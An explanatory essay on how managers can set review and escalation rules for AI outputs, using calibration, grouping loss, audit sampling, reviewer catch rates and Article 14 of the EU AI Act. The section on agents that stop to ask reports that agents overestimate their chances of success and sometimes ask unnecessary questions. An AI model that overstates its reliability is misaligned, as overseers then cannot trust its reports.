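The user in the last example would save money if something other than confidence showed which tasks were routine. That information can be valuable even when a model looks well calibrated overall. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 92% on each of 1,000 tasks.

| Difficulty class | Tasks | Stated confidence | Success rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
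| Easy | 900 | 92% | 97% | 27 |
| Hard | 100 | 92% | 70% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 94.3% | 57 |

The overall results suggest that the model is slightly underconfident. Recalibrating it on all the tasks together would raise its confidence to 94.3% and increase the error on the hard tasks. With a cutoff of 90%, the software would accept everything both before and after recalibration.

The hard tasks are 100 of the 1,000 tasks and contain 30 of the 57 errors. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, accepting everything costs $570. Reviewing only the hard tasks costs $370, which is $100 for the checks and $270 for the errors on easy tasks. This saves $200 without improving the model. Reviewing all the tasks would cost $1,000.

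Researchers call the error that remains in such a case grouping loss. It arises when answers with different chances of being right receive the same confidence. In this example, the calibration loss is (0.92 − 0.943)², or about 0.0005. The grouping loss is

0.9 × (0.97 − 0.943)² + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.943)² ≈ 0.0066

which is about twelve times as large. The expected calibration error depends only on the gap of 2.3 points between 92% and 94.3%, so it misses most of the problem.

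*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. The two errors could cancel out, leaving its confidence perfectly calibrated on average. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that image and language models could still have large differences of this kind after recalibration.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the small model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistently it answered. The calibration curve for all the answers was close to the diagonal. The model was reasonably well calibrated for Americans and French people, but very badly calibrated for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Averaged over everyone, the estimated grouping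 loss was only 0.2, compared with a calibration loss of 1.3 on the same scale. The 0.2 is a lower limit, but a gap between confidence and accuracy can clearly be severe for some groups and still have little effect on the average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found larger gaps in GPT-5-mini. Its average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of online comments. They inferred these estimates from how often the model escalated, so the figures are a less direct measure than stated confidence.

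Recalibrating each difficulty class separately would lower confidence on the hard tasks to 70% and raise it on the easy ones to 97%. That changes the order of the scores as well as their level, so Rabanser and Papernot's argument about order doesn't count against this kind of correction. They themselves recommend scores that draw on more information about each task.

A manager who looks for hard classes can also mistake ordinary classes for hard ones. Suppose she has 30 classes of claim, the model is right 94.3% of the time on every class, and her staff check 20 claims from each. By luck alone, about three of the classes will probably show an accuracy of 85% or less. If she has every later claim in those classes reviewed, each check will cost $1 and prevent an average loss of only 57 cents. This is an example of linear dependency, and the artifact view is right to imply that she should check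 new claims from the three classes before paying for more review. If a class is really hard, its accuracy will stay low.

### Tasks that weaker systems could not do

Companies often save money by giving each task to a cheap model first and passing it to a stronger one only if the cheap model fails or has low confidence. The tasks that reach the stronger model are therefore filtered much like the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

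Suppose a strong model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks and gets 900 right. A company then puts a cheap model in front of it, which solves 800 of the tasks, and automatic checks send the other 200 to the strong model. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 20 of the strong model's 100 errors will be among those 200 tasks, and it will still be right about 90% of the time. But if 60 of its errors are among them, it will be right on only 140, or 70%, while still stating 90% confidence. If each error costs $10 and each review costs $1, accepting all 200 answers would cost $600, and reviewing them would cost $200. Someone who relied on the model's record on all 1,000 tasks would see no reason to review any of the 200.

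Models find many of the same tasks hard. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared sequences of models on five benchmarks. Using two models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Longer sequences helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well and reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain did not last when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. A model's low confidence is therefore a weak reason to try another model if both find the same tasks hard.

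A confident answer can also contain an error that a second model would make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheap AI judge that passed its least confident verdicts to a more expensive one. On six of seven sets of comparisons, the cheap judge's confidence was somewhat useful for finding its mistakes, with an area under the ROC curve between .57 and .70. But shared errors were most common among its most confident verdicts, which such a system keeps. The system can beat the expensive judge only on verdicts that the cheap judge gets right and the expensive one would get wrong, which were very rare. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a confident answer is right.

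This kind of selection can also change without warning. If the company installs a better cheap model, it will solve some of the tasks the old one passed on, and the tasks that still reach the strong model will probably be harder. The strong model's success rate at 90% confidence could then fall even though the strong model hasn't changed. The company would need to measure that rate again on the remaining tasks.

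### What each cause means for review

Anyone who relies on a model's confidence can lose money from a persistent gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy, whatever caused it. The cause mainly affects which correction works and for how long.

| Cause of the hard-easy effect | Does the gap return on new tasks? | Consequence for review |
|---|---|---|
| Linear dependency (luck in scoring) | No | Extra review of the apparently hard tasks may waste money, so check a new sample first |
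| Random errors in reported confidence | Yes, and its size depends on the mixture of tasks | Recalibration corrects the average, but some hard tasks still receive the same confidence as easy ones |
| Weak adjustment for difficulty | Yes | Move the cutoff if each stated figure corresponds to one success rate; otherwise, set review separately for each difficulty class |
| Selection of tasks | Yes, while the same filter is in place | Measure the success rate on the tasks that reach the model, and measure it again when the filter changes |

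## Escalation rules for unusually difficult tasks

A manager who tries to set review rules separately for each difficulty class soon runs short of past cases with known answers and of reviewers' time. Both are scarcest for unusually difficult tasks.

### A separate cutoff for each class

AI agents can be far more reliable at one kind of work than at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From August 1 to October 18, they succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

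Task length made less difference. In October, the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a gap of 11 points. The gap between the two kinds of work was much larger, at 54 points, which suggests that users should sort tasks by kind first, though these two kinds may be extreme cases.

These rates don't measure the agents' confidence. They also don't mean that 75% of the finished model-serving code was wrong, because the failures probably include tasks where a researcher had to step in.

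To set a cutoff, a manager needs past answers with known results, sorted by class and stated confidence. At the earlier costs of $1 for a check and $10 for an error, she should accept answers that are right at least 90% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Success rate on car claims | Success rate on flood claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 91% |
| 85% | 93% | 74% |
| 75% | 81% | 60% |

She should accept car claims at 85% confidence or more, but flood claims only at 95% or more. If she used 85% for both, about a quarter of the flood claims accepted at 85% confidence would be wrong. If she used 95% for both, her staff would spend $1 checking each car claim at 85%, when accepting it unchecked would lose only 70 cents on average.

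She can base the classes on the type of claim, the amount or the hours a person would need. Akimitsu's results suggest that a model's own rating of difficulty is a poor substitute. When a task fits none of the classes, it is safest to review tasks of that kind until she has enough results to give them their own class.

Cutoffs also go out of date. In March, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October that rate had doubled. The agents may have improved, but researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Either way, a cutoff based on the March results would have been wrong by October.

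### Groups that overlap

A claim can belong to several groups at once. It might involve a flood, come from a new customer and exceed $50,000. A model can be calibrated on each of these groups and still be overconfident where they overlap. Suppose it states 90% confidence on 400 claims, 100 of each kind below.

| Success rate | New customers | Existing customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
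| Flood claims | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Fire claims | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| All claims | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model is overconfident by 10 points on new customers' flood claims, but it looks perfectly calibrated on floods, fires, new customers and existing customers because every total is 90%. At the costs above, accepting a new customer's flood claim loses $2 on average, twice the price of a check.

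Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. It covers only the groups on the list, so the manager would have to include new customers' flood claims as a separate group.

A simple way to approach this standard is to find a group of tasks where answers with the same stated confidence have a success rate that differs from that confidence, replace the confidence with that rate, and search again. The search has to be repeated because correcting one group can make the confidence less accurate in another group that shares some of its tasks.

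The process ends after at most 2,000 corrections if each one covers at least 5% of the answers and moves their confidence by at least 10 points. This limit follows from scoring each answer by the squared difference between its confidence and its result, where the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correction that moves the confidence of a share w of all answers by an amount g, to match their observed success rate, lowers the average score by w × g². Each correction therefore lowers the average by at least 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005. The average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1 / 0.0005, or 2,000, corrections.

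Finding enough past tasks with known results is harder. Five fields, four types of task and three lengths make 60 combinations, so 1,000 such tasks would provide about 17 for each. If the true success rate is 80%, a rate measured on 17 tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The error would be larger once the manager split the tasks by stated confidence.

Labels take the most expert time where the work is most advanced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals. For each batch of 15, four of them spent 90 minutes on the proposals and another hour discussing their disagreements, for a total of about 90 hours. Removing unclear cases left 92 pairs, so each usable comparison took about an hour of expert time. Even with all 92 pairs,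 a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction.

A manager with few cases in each class can move the class's measured rate part of the way toward the overall rate. If the model got 14 of 20 claims right in one class and 90% right overall, she could add 20 imaginary claims at the overall rate, which gives (14 + 18) / 40, or 80%. This guards against mistaking bad luck in a small sample for difficulty. But if the class is hard, the adjusted rate will be too high until she has seen many more cases. For classes that experts already expect to be hard, she should add the imaginary claims at a lower rate.

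### Cutoffs that allow for luck

A cutoff can look good on past cases partly by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method that accounts for this. They used AI models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and wanted the accepted verdicts to match the human majority at least 90% of the time.

The method needs a set of cases with known human preferences, 500 in the main test. It starts with a strict confidence cutoff, such as 99.9%, and uses the cases that pass to calculate an upper limit on the rate of disagreement with the human preferences. It then lowers the cutoff in steps as long as that limit stays at or below 10%. If a cheap model isn't confident enough about a case, a stronger one tries, and if none is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

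They tested this on summaries of online posts, randomly splitting the data 1,000 times into cases for setting the cutoff and cases for testing it.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of GPT-4's verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdicts at 90% confidence or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest cutoff that reached 90% agreement on past cases, with GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
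| Use the upper limit, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method failed in more than half the runs because it chose a cutoff that only just worked on past cases, partly by luck. The fourth judged nearly as many cases and reached the target in 90.8% of runs. Jung and colleagues had set its error level so that at least 90% of runs should succeed.

The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted cases, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on the hard cases, as in the example of 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

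A manager could apply the method to each class separately if every class had enough cases. By the team's formula, even a class with no errors would need at least 22 accepted cases before the upper limit fell to 10%.

Average accuracy can also hide a class that gets worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer only when their confidence is high enough. In five image and text datasets, answering selectively could raise average accuracy while widening the differences between groups, and stricter cutoffs lowered accuracy in some groups. The example below shows how that can happen.

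| Class | Tasks | Accuracy on all tasks | Tasks accepted at 90% confidence or more | Accuracy on accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 93.7% | 600 | 98.0% |
| Unusual | 100 | 64.0% | 30 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 90.7% | 630 | 95.7% |

The cutoff raises the accuracy of accepted answers by 5 points overall but lowers it by 14 points on unusual tasks, where the model is wrong more often when it is confident than when it isn't. The software accepts fewer answers to unusual tasks, so fewer errors get through, 15 instead of 36. But only half of the accepted answers to those tasks are right. Raising the cutoff can't fix this, so the manager needs a different rule for unusual tasks.

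### Auditing accepted answers

If staff check only the answers with low confidence, they will never find out how many of the others are wrong. They also need to check a random sample of the answers that the software accepts.

If a share e of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 59 clean checks is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A manager whose staff check 59 random answers and find no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To conclude with the same confidence that it is below 1%, she needs 299 clean checks.

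The samples have to be larger if the staff find any errors.

| Errors found | Checks needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

She should decide how many checks to run before starting. If her staff find an error in the first 59 and keep checking until the results fit some row of the table, her actual confidence level will be below 95%.

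The smallest sample often sends an acceptable class to full review. If the true error rate in a class is 2%, well below the 5% limit, 59 checks have only a 30% chance of finding no errors. With 124 checks and up to two errors allowed, the chance of passing rises to about 55%. The manager may therefore need several hundred checks to avoid an unnecessary full review.

If staff check the same percentage of every class, they learn the least about rare ones. At 5% of accepted answers, a class with 10,000 answers gets 500 checks and a class with 200 gets ten. Ten checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 26%. Difficult classes are often rare, so the manager should set a number of checks for each class instead of a percentage. If a class has only 40 accepted answers a month, her staff may as well check them all.

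She also has to allow for the number of classes. Suppose she has 30, each with an error rate of exactly 5%. If her staff make 59 checks per class, there is a 77% chance that at least one class passes by luck. To be 95% confident about all 30 at once, she would need about 125 clean checks in each, or 3,750 in total.

A random audit shows how many errors are in the answers it was drawn from, but it is a less reliable guide to next month's answers, because a single new mistake can spoil many of them. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released in October 2026, all in one day, because a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. An audit in September could not have detected a mistake that first appeared in October, so staff should spread their checks over the month.

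### Reviewing a whole class

When no level of confidence identifies answers reliable enough to accept, or the manager has too few past cases to know, the simplest rule is to review every answer in that class of tasks, whatever the model's stated confidence. This rule works even if a model's confidence stays high on hard tasks, as o1's did on Humanity's Last Exam.

Escalation takes reviewers' time, and checking the class with the highest error rate is not always the best use of it. Suppose 75% of the answers in one class are wrong and each answer takes an hour to check, while 21% of the answers in another class are wrong and each takes ten minutes. A reviewer who catches every error will find 0.75 errors an hour in the first class and 1.26 in the second. The first class deserves priority only if its errors are at least 1.7 times as harmful. A manager with too few reviewers for both could stop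 using the model for the first class, since her staff would have to redo most of its work anyway.

Swedish researchers tested a rule of this kind in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports their randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Live Science, *'A second set of eyes'*).

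Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Women in the AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. In an earlier analysis, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

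The AI system never cleared a mammogram by itself, so the trial supports using AI to decide how much human review a case gets, not whether it gets any. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, because the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. The scores measure the risk of cancer, not the chance that the AI system is wrong. The second radiologist read the cases where cancer was most likely, which are also where a missed finding matters most.

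Even the lowest score did not rule out cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a sample with an unusually large number of cancers, 1,254. About 80% of them had a score of 10, but 26 had a score of 1. Screening found only three of those 26, and the other 23 came to light between screenings. Some of the 23 may not have been visible on the mammogram, and an auditor who only reread the same images might have missed most of them. Where the correct answer emerges later, as it does with many diagnoses and some insurance claims, auditors should also check what happened afterwards.

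### Agents that stop to ask

With coding agents, people often review less as tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by AI agents that use the company's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. A person can still check the finished product, so the lower figure doesn't prove that complex work gets too little review.

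In half a million sessions, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can to some extent recognize its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Asking twice as often on complex tasks could still be far too little. If the agent's error rate were ten times as high on those tasks, a larger share of its errors would go unnoticed than on simple ones. Many of the stops also had little to do with whether the work was correct. In 35% of them, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. A manager therefore can't rely on an agent's questions to replace review, especially since agents tend to overestimate their chances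 of success.

She could instead require approval for particular actions. About 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing all of these would take about eight checks per 1,000 actions and would catch the errors that nobody can undo. Claude models classified the actions, so the true share could be higher or lower. The rule also wouldn't help with a series of reversible steps that add up to a bad result.

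### Reviewers who miss errors

All these rules depend on reviewers, who make mistakes too. Let r be the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. As before, p is the chance that an answer is right, c the cost of a check and L the loss from an uncaught error. Accepting an answer costs (1 − p) × L on average. Reviewing it costs

c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L

because some errors get past the reviewer. Review is cheaper when

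1 − p > c / (r × L)

If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, a check that catches every error is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 10%. That threshold rises to 12.5% if checks catch 80% of errors, and to 20% if they catch half. If they catch 10% or less, a check never saves more than it costs.

Reviewers will probably miss more errors on tasks that are hard for both people and the model. Suppose the manager has measured the catch rate in two classes.

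| Class | Chance of error | Catch rate | Average loss prevented by a $1 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 15% | 90% | $1.35 |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | $0.90 |

Checking is worth its cost in the routine class but not in the hard one, even though the hard class has twice as many errors. She still shouldn't accept the hard answers unchecked, since each loses $3 on average. She could look for a specialist who catches more than a third of the errors at the same price, give reviewers better tools, or have people do these tasks without the model.

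Catch rates are hard to measure because reviewers may work differently in a test. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which came from women with cancer.

| Setting | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI support | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI support | 75% | 86% |

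Radiologists caught more cancers when cancer was common, but they also raised many more false alarms. A manager who tests her reviewers on a set of claims where half are wrong may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch in ordinary work. The problem is worst for audits of accepted answers, where errors should be rare. If auditors catch 80% of errors, 59 audits that find no errors show an error rate below about 6%, and showing a rate below 5% would take 74.

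With AI support, the radiologists in the study raised fewer false alarms but found 23 fewer cancers. They missed 39 that they had detected without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. Showing reviewers in an escalation system the model's answer and confidence could also change what they catch, so the manager should measure their catch rate when they have the same information they will have at work.

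### When experts disagree

For some tasks, nobody can say for certain whether a reviewer was right. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers agree with their benchmark's preferred proposals 77% of the time, while the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. The researchers were choosing between two proposals, so guessing would produce agreement half the time, and 77% should not be used as a catch rate.

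Agreement can give a rough idea of accuracy, though. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is correct about 87% of the time. If researchers share misconceptions, they will sometimes agree on the wrong proposal, and their real accuracy will be lower.

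The 77% also comes from clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, agreement across all judgments on proposals for the same question was 53%, which implies an accuracy of only about 62%. Reviewers of ordinary research proposals also see unclear cases, so 62% is probably a better guide to the accuracy of a single reviewer's first opinion. Agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, so having two reviewers discuss a difficult case may help, but only where they end up confident.

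Reviewers who disagree this often will also reject some good answers. Suppose a person simply replaces the model's choice with their own, and a wrong choice costs L whoever makes it. If the person is right with probability q and the model with probability p, asking the person pays when

q − p > c / L

If we treat the preferred proposals as correct, researchers outscored the best model by 17 points on the benchmark. Asking a researcher would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than 17% of the loss from choosing the worse proposal. The researchers' advantage might disappear on less clear pairs, and then the right response to low confidence would be to collect more evidence before anyone decides.

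CoDoC, a medical system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in 2023, applies a similar comparison to diagnosis. It learns from past cases that include the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, then works out for each range of scores whether to rely on the AI or defer to a clinician. On past UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading without missing more cancers, and it would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

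This approach is attractive for hard tasks because it doesn't assume that people are right whenever the model is unsure. But it needs cases with both a clinician's judgment and a known correct answer, and those are scarce at the frontier. The researchers also used records of past decisions, so they could not observe how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC passed to them. The radiologists in the mammogram study changed their behavior when the mix of cases changed.

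### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it or decide not to use it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026.

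Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't specify a confidence cutoff, an audit size or a minimum catch rate. A company could therefore choose any of the rules above, but an overall success rate might not give overseers a proper understanding of the system's limits. An overseer who knew only the average success rate of OpenAI's coding agents would not know that they finished 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another.

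The article does require full review for one class of decisions. When a company uses AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

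If two reviewers each catch 80% of false face matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But a stranger who closely resembles the person in the photograph may fool both reviewers, just as two models can both fail on a hard task. If the second reviewer catches only half of the false matches the first one missed, 10% will get through.
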